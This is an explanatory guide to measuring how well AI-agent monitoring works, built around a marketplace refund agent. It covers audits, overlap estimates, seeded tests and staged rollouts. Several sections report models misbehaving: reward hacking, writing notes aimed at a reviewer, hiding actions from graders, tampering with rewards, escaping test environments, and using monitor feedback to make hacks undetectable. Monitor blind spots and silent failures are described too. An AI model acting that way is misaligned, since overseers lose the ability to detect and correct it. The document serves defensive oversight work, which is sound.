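Criminals can copy the magnetic stripe of a payment card onto a fake card. A chip is much harder to copy, but it does not protect purchases where the buyer types the card number into a website. In the US, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2018), and counterfeit-card fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion. ABA Banking Journal (2018) reports that fraud on remote payments rose by more than 3 cents per $100 spent, to 15.45 cents. The overall rate of card fraud barely changed, falling from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100.

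This looks like thieves moving online, although we can't tell from the totals whether the same thieves moved. Displacement also isn't the full explanation, because the Kansas City Fed found that from 2015 to 2021, debit-card fraud rates on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose for both in-person and remote payments.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) has more recent figures. The UK had adopted chip cards before 2016, so these figures show where fraud ended up rather than fraud as it moved.

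| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
| Remote purchases, average loss per case | £301 | £132 |
| All card fraud, losses | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |

Remote purchases now account for 71% of UK card-fraud losses. In the European Economic Area, remote payments made up about 83% of card fraud by value in 2024, but only 28% of card spending, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*.

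Banks responded by asking online buyers for further proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode. UK Finance says criminals now trick cardholders into revealing these codes, though the extra checks have reduced the average loss. The consumer organization Which? suggests that fraudsters may also choose smaller transactions to escape notice, and the EBA and ECB suggest the same about low-value card fraud. Both are plausible explanations for the lower average loss, but the totals don't show how much each contributes.

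Even so, UK card fraud fell by about a third relative to card spending between 2016 and 2025. EBA (2025) concludes that stronger authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, while fraud that relies on manipulating the payer is growing. A company that measured only counterfeit card fraud would greatly overestimate its success, so the marketplace should track both total losses and the type of false claim that a new check targets.

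### Splitting payments below a limit

Some US bank customers divide a large sum of cash into several deposits so that none exceeds the $10,000 reporting limit. This practice, called structuring, is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Banks respond by monitoring totals as well as single deposits. A deposit just below the limit is weak evidence of structuring on its own, since a shop may deposit $9,000 every Friday because that is what it earns.

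A pileup below a limit is more informative. Suppose a person has to approve every refund above $200, and the marketplace receives this many requests a week:

| Amount | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $180 to $190 | 400 | 400 |
| $190 to $200 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Just above $200, up to $210 | 350 | 200 |

Most of the peak between $190 and $200 existed before the limit, because many goods cost $199. The evidence of adaptation is the 150 requests that seem to have moved across the limit.

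The agent could also split refunds. If it needs approval to pay $300, it might issue two $150 refunds for the same order, perhaps only because that is the quickest way to finish the task. Applying the limit to each order's total would prevent this, whoever is responsible.

### When a retrained monitor chases its own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Fraudsters adapting to a monitor are a special case of this effect.

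Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that the company collects while it uses that model. Loss is a measure of how wrong the model is. The company retrains by choosing the settings with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

θ(next) = the θ that minimizes average loss on D(θ(current))

The new model changes people's behavior, which changes the data for the next round. This loop has settled when retraining produces the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will settle on a single model if:

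ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 only if people's behavior responds weakly enough to the model.

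Suppose the marketplace's monitor estimates the average size of a false claim and concentrates its checks on claims near that size. False claimants respond by making claims of other sizes. If the monitor minimizes the squared error of its estimate, γ and β are both 2, so the loop settles if the average false claim moves by less than $1 for each $1 change in the estimate. The stable estimate in this example is $80, and the monitor starts at $100.

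| Response to a $1 rise in the estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims fall by $0.50 | $100 | $70 | $85 | $78 | $81 | $79 |
| Claims fall by $1.00 | $100 | $60 | $100 | $60 | $100 | $60 |
| Claims fall by $1.20 | $100 | $56 | $109 | $45 | $121 | $30 |

In the first row, retraining soon makes little difference. In the second, the monitor is always looking for the previous round's fraud. In the third, its estimates get worse with each round.

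Real fraudsters may not adjust this smoothly. If word spreads that the marketplace is checking electronics, many of them may switch to cosmetics within a day. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice and can quickly destabilize retraining. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any one of the theorem's conditions fails. The theory also assumes that fraudsters always respond to the same model in the same way, but real fraudsters keep learning.

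Retraining every week doesn't necessarily help the monitor catch up. If labels take six weeks to arrive, each new version reflects claims from six weeks earlier, so each round in the table takes about six weeks. Changing the estimate by less each time can help more. If the company averages each new estimate with the previous one, even the estimates in the third row settle, going from $100 to $78 and then to about $80. A real monitor could get a similar effect by training on several months of cases instead of only the latest ones, but it would be slower to adapt to a new scheme.

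A monitor can stop changing with retraining and still be bad. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is close to the best possible one if people respond weakly to it and the loss meets certain conditions. But a model close to the best can still perform badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest loss. In the marketplace, the number of alerts might level off because false claims have moved to a department that the monitor rarely checks. The company would need sellers' complaints or random reviews to find out.

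### Who adapts to the monitoring of an AI agent

Customers who lie to the refund agent are the closest match to card thieves. They profit from a successful attack and learn from each refusal. They can also argue with the agent, much as criminals now talk cardholders into giving up their passcodes. It is hard to predict how quickly they will adapt. Tax and colleagues found little research on how fraudsters adapt, even in ordinary online commerce.

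An experiment in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report suggests that a model can evade a monitor much more effectively when it gets feedback from that monitor. The experiment used reward hacks, in which a model earns a reward in training without properly doing the task. Anthropic took transcripts of hacks that its monitor reliably detected and asked Claude Mythos Preview to make the hacks less noticeable. When the model had one attempt at each, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still detected every hack often enough to treat it as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

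Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for its own use, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. A dishonest customer's situation is somewhat similar to the test, with many attempts but much less feedback. The marketplace should therefore tell customers which policy they failed to meet, so that honest ones can correct a mistake, but not what triggered the monitor. It should also count repeated attempts by the same customer.

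The agent itself may change if its developer trains it to produce outcomes that look good. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers. A refund agent rewarded for fewer complaints could learn to make better decisions, but it could also learn to make complaining difficult.

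To test what happens if such problems go uncorrected, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause wider misbehavior, though normal training would include far fewer of these tasks.

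Developers can cause a similar change without training on alerts. Suppose version A of the refund agent makes 30 wrong payments a week and the monitor catches 18. Version B makes 36, but they are harder to recognize, so the monitor catches only 12. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest alerts will choose B. After many rounds of this, the agent may become very good at avoiding alerts, even though neither the agent nor the developer intended it.

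Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that selecting against visible reward hacking may favor hacks that are harder to see. It does not measure this effect, but Anthropic's April report identifies a similar risk from repeatedly adjusting a model to do well on the same tests. A company that only buys agents also faces this risk, because it can keep rewriting their instructions until the alerts stop.

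An agent may reason about being watched. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that in one training episode, Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but didn't write this in its scratchpad. Nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic found involved earlier internal versions of the model. In one of the break-ins Anthropic found in July, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic later concluded that the model's actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet.

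These cases make an agent's written reasoning less reliable as evidence, but they don't show that agents routinely plan around their monitors. Outcome signals don't depend on that reasoning, though an agent that understood the signals could still misbehave only toward people who rarely complain. In its April report, Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months, but considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

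### What training on the monitor's signal teaches

It seems natural to train an agent to avoid whatever triggers alerts. The difficulty is that the number of alerts depends on two things:

alerts on wrong payments = wrong payments × chance that the monitor catches each one

Suppose the agent makes 30 wrong payments and the monitor catches 60% of them, raising 18 alerts. If training cuts the alerts to 9, the agent may now be making 15 wrong payments that are as easy to catch as before, or it may still be making 30, of which the monitor catches only 30%. The reward is the same in both cases, so training does not favor the first.

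The same problem arises when a developer rewards or penalizes a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task. The model may stop writing down bad intentions but still act on them. Anthropic tries to avoid such training for this reason, but in August 2026 it reported that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to include it. In April, it had paused all changes to its training tasks for about a month to rebuild the system behind them.

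Anthropic's April report estimated that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Its August risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives 5.1% for that model, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three versions of Claude Opus. The August figures count only the leaked episodes that Anthropic used in training, which may explain why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower. Mowshowitz regards the August figures as minimums because Anthropic found more leaks after it thought it had fixed nearly all of them.

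According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, Mythos Preview, the model with the most leaked reasoning, was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden actions from monitors that could read its reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes the leak did substantial damage. The comparison doesn't show how much damage the leak did, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than earlier models, and that could help it hide things. Redwood Research suspects that accidental leaks aren't the main reason Claude's written reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models. Claude doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answers, so ordinary training on the answers may affect both.

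The error would have taken little work to find. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward system received. A sample of that size would miss an 8% leak only about once in 4,000 times, if the reader knew to look for it. Redwood also suggests changing only a model's reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. The marketplace could run the same test on any information that is supposed to stay out of its agent's training.

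Anthropic also had to consider this problem when it added a safety check to training. After the July break-ins, it built a classifier for its evaluations that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a similar classifier for training, with changes meant to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection, but did not explain those changes. A developer could leave flagged attempts out of training instead of scoring them as failures, but this would only weaken the incentive, because an attempt the classifier missed could still earn a reward.

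### Using some outcome signals and keeping others apart

Outcome signals are too useful to exclude from training. If sellers' complaints show that the agent misreads a clause about opened goods, it would be irresponsible to leave the error uncorrected just to keep the complaints as an independent measure. Real outcomes are also better training targets than how good the agent's work looks, since it is usually easier to write a convincing note about a refund than to get a missing parcel delivered.

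Once a company trains an agent on a signal, improvement in that signal is weaker evidence that the agent has improved. The company then needs a separate check, which will become less informative if the company trains on it too.

Anthropic's April report describes a compromise modeled on how machine learning researchers split data. Anthropic doesn't train directly on what its monitors find. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. They take the training data for the fix from a third source, then use the original monitors as a separate check. For a simple fault, such as refusing harmless requests, Anthropic considers it reasonable to train directly on examples of the right behavior. For subtler faults, it first looks for the cause. When Claude refused too many requests about AI safety research, for example, Anthropic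 traced the refusals to an imbalance in other training data and corrected it without training on any safety research requests.

This arrangement is sensible, but the separation is incomplete. The monitors' findings still influence which problems Anthropic fixes, and each round of fixes brings another risk that the model's behavior will improve only where the monitors can observe it.

The marketplace could use complaints to correct its agent and use warehouse reconciliations only to check the result. If complaints fall by half but the number of refunds without a returned parcel stays the same, the agent has probably become better at preventing complaints. A weaker check would be to leave complaints from a random 20% of sellers out of the corrections and use them to test the agent. This could show whether the agent had learned only about particular cases, but an agent that had learned to discourage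 complaints in general would also discourage them from those sellers.

### Comparing behavior before and after an update

A company usually knows when it installed a new version of its agent, so it can compare refunds from the weeks before and after, using cohorts of the same age. If reports after two weeks rise from 12 to 24 per cohort exactly when the new version starts, the update is the likely cause. If they rise slowly over the next two months, customers may have been learning how to exploit the agent.

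The company can also keep the old version and have both versions decide the same 2,000 requests, carrying out only one decision for each. Because the customers and their stories are identical, any difference must come from the agents or from chance. Anthropic used the same idea in its reward hacking experiment, running its simulations on the model before and after the harmful training. A bank can't undo what thieves have learned, but a developer can go back to an earlier version of an agent, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February.

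The dates help only if the company changes one thing at a time. If it updates the agent and the monitor on the same day, a fall in alerts could mean that the agent is making better decisions or that the monitor is missing more. The company should leave a few weeks between the two updates, or run the old monitor alongside the new one. It should also record changes to its other checks, and choose a supplier that gives notice before replacing the model.

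An agent's behavior can also change between updates if it keeps notes or shares them with other agents. The Claude agents that dropped part of a research assignment got the idea from a shared notebook, without any update to the model. The marketplace should save dated copies of anything its agents can write to and later read, and treat a large change in those notes like an update.

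## Measuring what the monitoring misses

The marketplace's reviewers usually confirm about 18 wrong payments a week. Suppose next month they confirm only four a week. The agent may have improved, customers may have found stories that the monitor doesn't recognize, or someone may have changed a setting so that most refunds no longer reach the monitor. Any of these would produce the same drop in confirmed cases.

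To find out which it is, the company has to estimate how many bad refunds it misses. It can audit refunds at random, compare what two separate channels find, or insert known bad cases and count how many the monitoring catches.

### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers draw refunds by lot, ignoring the monitor's risk scores, and count the bad ones. Finding none doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of all refunds is bad, the chance that n random refunds are all good is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

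(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 audits find no bad refunds, the upper bound on the rate is 0.1%, or 100 bad refunds a week. The audits could easily miss the 30 a week that people eventually report, because at that rate they would find none 41% of the time.

To lower the bound to 0.03%, the company needs about 10,000 audits without a bad refund. At 200 reviews a week, that takes 50 weeks and leaves none for alerts. The audits will probably find some bad refunds, too. If the true rate is 0.03%, they will find three on average, and finding three would put the bound at about 78 bad refunds a week.

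| Bad refunds found | Upper bound per week after 3,000 audits | Upper bound per week after 10,000 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | 158 | 47 |
| 3 | 258 | 78 |

These bounds assume that reviewers recognize every bad refund. If they recognize only half, each bound doubles, so 3,000 clean audits would be consistent with up to 200 bad refunds a week. Reviewers can't recognize some bad refunds from the file, such as a refund to a customer who has promised to return the goods but won't. Auditing refunds that are 13 weeks old avoids much of this problem, because the warehouse records are complete by then, but the company learns about a new fault three months late.

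If 59 randomly chosen refusals are all correct, the company can rule out a refusal error rate of 5% or more. Audits also work for small groups with high stakes. If the marketplace pays 2,000 refunds a week that are each above $500, and 3,000 audits of such refunds over several weeks find no errors, the upper bound is two bad refunds a week.

Anthropic's April 2026 report describes some auditing of this kind, in which researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that monitor and score Claude. They picked a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that ignored the scores, and found few important misses. But if they read 100 random transcripts and found no misses at all, there could still be misses in up to 3% of all transcripts.

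### Overlap between two channels

Suppose that over three months in the furniture department, transcript review finds 60 bad refunds and outcome signals reveal 40, with 24 cases on both lists. Transcript review therefore caught 24 of the 40 cases that the outcome signals revealed, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all bad refunds, its own 60 cases are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

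The two lists contain 76 different cases (60 + 40 − 24), so the company missed about 24. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. A 95% range for the total is about 81 to 118 cases, so the company missed between about 5 and 42.

The formula also assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. That is rarely true, because a conspicuous mistake is easier for both channels to find. The table shows how the same three numbers could come from 200 bad refunds:

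| Type of mistake | Actual cases | Found by transcript review | Found by outcome signals | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 36 | 24 | 22 |
| Subtle | 160 | 24 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

The company would still estimate 100 bad refunds and 24 misses, but it would have missed 124. Applying the formula separately to each type gives about 39 conspicuous cases and 192 subtle ones, which is closer to the truth. The estimate for subtle cases is sensitive to small changes, though, because it is based on an overlap of only two cases. An overlap of three would reduce it to 128.

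Cases that neither channel can find don't affect the estimate. If another 500 customers believed a wrong refusal and never complained, and the transcripts looked convincing, the estimate would still be 100. The company should therefore compare channels that are as different as possible. A warehouse clerk who opens boxes is probably less likely than a second language model to miss the same cases as a transcript monitor.

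The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the company repays the seller whenever transcript review finds a bad refund, and 12 sellers who would have complained therefore don't. The outcome list shrinks to 28 cases and the overlap to 12, so the estimated total rises to 140. Warehouse reconciliation is less prone to this problem because a missing parcel is still missing after the company repays the seller.

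### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a known bad case that the company inserts to see whether the monitoring catches it. The company might copy a confirmed bad refund, change the names and dates, and mix it into the week's ordinary refunds. If 16 of 20 such cases reach a reviewer who recognizes them as bad, the measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%.

Recall then gives an estimate of the number of misses:

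missed cases ≈ cases found × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

If the reviewers find 18 real cases in a week and recall is 60%, they missed about 12.

The company can test outcome signals too. Staff could mail ten empty boxes to the warehouse as customer returns, then count how many the warehouse reports and how long each report takes. The company should keep all these test cases out of its weekly error counts and training data, and shouldn't tell reviewers which cases are tests.

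It matters where a test case enters the system. Anthropic tested the second stage of its monitoring, which discards 95% of what the first stage flags, by adding five transcripts to a day's internal traffic. The transcripts came from an exercise in which people played a misbehaving AI. The second stage kept four of the five, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

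Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's August figures as showing larger losses at the second stage, which discarded most of the real cases in two tests while cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185. Anthropic said in its April report that it regularly changes the second stage's filters without measuring the effect on recall. A seeded test is evidence only about the version it was run on, so the marketplace should repeat its tests after every change.

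The main weakness is that seeded cases may be easier to catch than real ones. If the marketplace measures 90% recall on obvious seeded cases but catches only 60% of real ones, it will conclude from 18 findings that it missed two cases when it actually missed 12.

Anthropic's April report shows how much a monitor's detection rate depends on the test. One monitor flagged 96% of conversations that testers had selected for stealthy misbehavior, but only 72% of short pieces of reasoning that a model had written while playing a misaligned AI. Another flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behavior, but almost none of the attacks that used a human tester's best strategy. An average of these rates would mean very little, because nobody knows which test most resembles the way an agent would actually misbehave.

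Transcript length also affects detection. On one difficult benchmark, the monitor's detection rate was 87%. It fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless text came before the misbehavior, and to 32% when the same amount also came after it. Anthropic considers the last condition less representative of its own setup, in which the monitor runs many times on one transcript. Still, a company whose agents work for hours shouldn't rely on tests that cover only five minutes of work.

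Developers can make tests realistic by reusing real failures. OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which its model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. Replays are realistic because the agent produces the behavior itself. But they include only kinds of misbehavior that somebody has already found, so they can't measure recall for other kinds.

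Developers can also test with an agent they have trained to misbehave. Anthropic trained one to put flaws in code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's monitoring detected the problem, but an audit of the model didn't, because it never created the conditions in which the model misbehaved. That is a good reason to seed the full range of work that agents do, not only the usual tasks.

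### Judging OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring from outside

OpenAI's March 2026 figures are a useful case for these methods. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reviews internal coding sessions within 30 minutes of their end. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

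Under the overlap formula, that last result implies that the monitor missed nothing, because the estimated total equals the monitor's own count when every case on the employees' list is also on the monitor's. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. The objection is right, and the conspicuous refunds raise the same problem. A perfect match is also weaker evidence when there are few reports. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor flagged all ten, its recall on such cases could still be as low as 74%.

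The absence of alerts at the highest level needs similarly careful interpretation. For 30 million sessions, the formula for random audits would put the upper bound on the rate at one serious case in 10 million sessions, but only for misbehavior that the monitor would recognize. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The staff's deliberate tests would be more informative if OpenAI published how many failed to trigger an alert.

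GovAI asks companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. Anthropic's test with five transcripts partly addresses this criticism, but it covers only one of the company's two monitors.

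The shares matter because losses multiply:

overall recall = share monitored × share flagged × share passed on × share recognized

Suppose a company monitors 85% of its agents' work, its monitor flags 90% of the bad cases in that work, the next stage passes 80% of those to reviewers, and reviewers recognize 90% of the bad cases they receive. Overall recall is then 55%, even though the company could truthfully advertise a monitor that flags 90% of bad cases.

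Estimates of how much of OpenAI's traffic is monitored vary widely. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored. In October, METR estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the company's internal agent traffic, counting only GPT-5.5 and models at least as powerful, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they were made seven months apart and may count different traffic, but an outsider relying on OpenAI's figure would have had no reason to expect METR's.

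Anthropic has expanded its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents, but according to Mowshowitz the monitoring skips steps in which an agent uses no tools. Mowshowitz recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. Even a very low rate would be worthwhile, because an audit can't bound how much misbehavior the monitoring misses among outputs the audit could never select.

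Detection lag is easy to report misleadingly. OpenAI's 30 minutes is the time until the monitor has reviewed a session, and a person still has to investigate the alert. An average lag also leaves out cases that nobody ever catches. The marketplace should report what share of its seeded cases it catches within a day, a week and 13 weeks. If the shares are 50%, 65% and 70%, a reader can see both the delay and the 30% still uncaught after 13 weeks.

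An outside review can help even without such figures. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

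Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see more than a company publishes. But their access was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact parts of it, although it made no redactions.

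### Monitors that silently stop

A monitor that isn't running raises no alerts, which can look like good behavior. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse of this kind that lasted eleven months. The case concerns misuse by people, but a monitor for agents could fail in the same way.

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests. Because the classifiers had never worked on these platforms, there was no drop in alerts to notice.

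Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published during this period, listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons and rated the risk from non-novel weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic revised its February assessment to low. Anthropic also said that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

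Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review doesn't show how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read only transcripts it had flagged. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, or planting known harmful ones to see whether Sonnet 5 flagged them, would have helped to estimate that number.

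As a precaution, the company can send a harmless seeded case through the monitor every day and alert an engineer if the monitor doesn't flag it. It has to do this for every route by which work reaches its agents. A daily test through Anthropic's public app would presumably have passed throughout those eleven months, while a test through a contractor's account would have failed on the first day.

Comparing the number of refunds paid with the number monitored, as in the TD Bank example, takes even less work and covers every refund. But it would miss a faulty monitor that receives every refund and rates them all as safe. A seeded case would reveal that fault too. The marketplace should include newly started agents in its daily tests, since METR found two settings in OpenAI's system that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its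 production safeguards, but Claims Journal reports that METR has not evaluated those fixes.

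## Acting on a late discovery

Even a well-tested monitor finds some faults weeks after they began, and the agent keeps repeating them in the meantime. The cost depends on how soon the company notices a fault and how quickly it can stop it:

expected damage = bad actions per week × harm per bad action × (weeks until detection + weeks until response)

Suppose a new version of the refund agent misreads the clause on opened goods and makes 30 extra wrong payments a week, at $80 each.

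| How the company finds and stops the fault | Weeks until detection | Weeks until response | Wrong payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a seller's complaint, then writes a fix | 6 | 1 | 210 | $16,800 |
| Acts on a cohort alarm, then writes a fix | 2 | 1 | 90 | $7,200 |
| Acts on a cohort alarm, restores the old version the same day | 2 | 0 | 60 | $4,800 |

Responding a week faster helps as much as detecting the problem a week sooner, and it is usually easier. To restore the old version in a day, a company only needs to have kept it ready to run.

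The formula assumes a steady rate, which is too optimistic if customers discover the fault and tell each other. If wrong payments start at 30 a week and double every week, they total 1,890 after six weeks and lose $151,200, compared with $14,400 at a steady rate. About half of that loss falls in the sixth week, so catching the fault one week earlier would avoid about half of it.

### Limiting the damage in advance

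A spending cap limits the loss however long detection takes, but a cap on the agent's total spending has to leave room for busy weeks. If the agent normally pays out $5 million a week and the cap is 20% higher, a fault could cost $1 million before the cap stops it. The misread clause adds only $2,400 a week and would never reach the cap. A limit per customer is tighter. For example, the company could let the agent pay each customer up to $300 for goods the warehouse hasn't received, and send anything above that to a person.

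Making an agent's actions reversible also helps, as long as the company can still undo them when it discovers the problem. If an agent moves files to a recycle bin for 30 days, the company can restore any file that someone notices is missing within that time. If most people notice only after six weeks, the bin should keep files for longer.

A holding period delays the action itself. Based on the reporting shares given earlier, holding every refund for a week would stop at most 20% of the usual wrong payments, or six a week, and would make tens of thousands of honest customers wait. It is better to hold only large refunds until the warehouse has opened the box. The company also needs to tell the seller about the refund when the hold begins. If sellers learn of a refund only when they are charged for it, the hold achieves nothing because it delays their complaints by as long as it delays the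 payment.

### Pacing a release by the time labels take

Staged release means giving a new agent a small share of the work and increasing that share as evidence comes in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, recommends such a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials, for studying AI's effects on mental health. But if the share grows faster than the labels arrive, the early stages provide little protection.

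Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 tasks a week, its use doubles weekly, and labels take 30 days to arrive. In 30 days, use grows by a factor of 2^(30/7), or about 20. When the first labels arrive, the agent is doing nearly 20,000 tasks a week and has done about 27,000 in total.

In general, if L is the verification latency and d is the time in which use doubles:

growth before the first labels = 2^(L/d)

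To keep that growth below a chosen factor G, the company needs:

d ≥ L ÷ log₂(G)

| Growth allowed before labels arrive | Shortest doubling time if labels take 30 days | Time from 1% of the work to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30 days | 199 days |
| 4 times | 15 days | 100 days |
| 20 times | 7 days | 46 days |

The choice of G depends on how much harm the company can accept. If n tasks have received their labels and none had a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, as with random audits. The expected number of failures in the next N tasks is then at most 3N/n. If the company can accept B failures before the next labels arrive:

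N ≤ n × B ÷ 3

For example, suppose the failure is sending one customer's address to another. After 6,000 refunds without such a leak, a company that could accept six leaks may let the agent decide another 12,000 refunds before waiting for labels again. If the company could accept only three, the next stage can't exceed 6,000 refunds, the size of the last one.

Strict pacing is often impractical. The marketplace's labels take 13 weeks to become complete. If the company doubled the agent's use only every 13 weeks, it would need about 20 months to reach full use, and it would have replaced the agent many times by then. The company could instead double use every two weeks, when 40% of the reports are in, and reach full use in about three months. It would then be relying on the faults that people report early, so it should wait for at least one monthly reconciliation before the larger increases.

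The company should choose the customers for each stage at random, since a trial on easy requests reveals little about how the agent handles hard ones. Even then, a small trial is better at revealing honest mistakes than weaknesses that fraudsters can exploit. When the new agent handles only 1% of the work, few fraudsters will encounter it, and those who do have little to gain from studying it.

### From the first complaint to the repair

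On 12 April, a seller contests an $80 refund for an opened item, and the log shows that the version installed on 1 March approved it. Someone first has to confirm that the refund was wrong and find out why. A quick test is to give the same request to the old version, the new version with its usual instructions, and the new version with the clause explained more clearly. If only the new version with its usual instructions approves the refund, the misreading is probably the cause.

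The company can contain the fault before fully explaining it if doing so takes little staff time. Switching off the agent would leave staff with 100,000 requests a week, which at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Sending staff only the requests about opened goods, or having the agent's old version handle those requests, would take far less staff time and can begin while the investigation continues. Before changing anything, the company should save a copy of the agent's instructions, notes and settings, or it may not be able to reproduce the fault later.

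The company then searches for related cases, as the next part describes, and repairs the damage. It owes the sellers their money whether or not they complained. Recovering refunds from customers is harder to justify, since most of them told the truth and relied on the agent's answer. The company should try any automatic correction on ten cases before applying it to hundreds, because a bad correction can do as much damage as the original fault.

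Next it notifies the people affected, any authority the law requires it to inform, and the model's supplier. The supplier may have other customers with the same problem who haven't noticed it yet.

The last step is to correct the monitor. The company should work out why it let these payments through and add some of the confirmed cases to the monitor's seeded tests. It should also enter the cases found by the search in the weekly statistics under the date of the payment. If it enters them all under the date of discovery, the statistics will wrongly show a sudden rise in errors in April.

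### Searching past activity for related cases

When a card investigator confirms a fraud, they go through the card's recent transactions with the cardholder. The cardholder can usually say at once which ones are genuine, so a single phone call may be enough to label 20 transactions.

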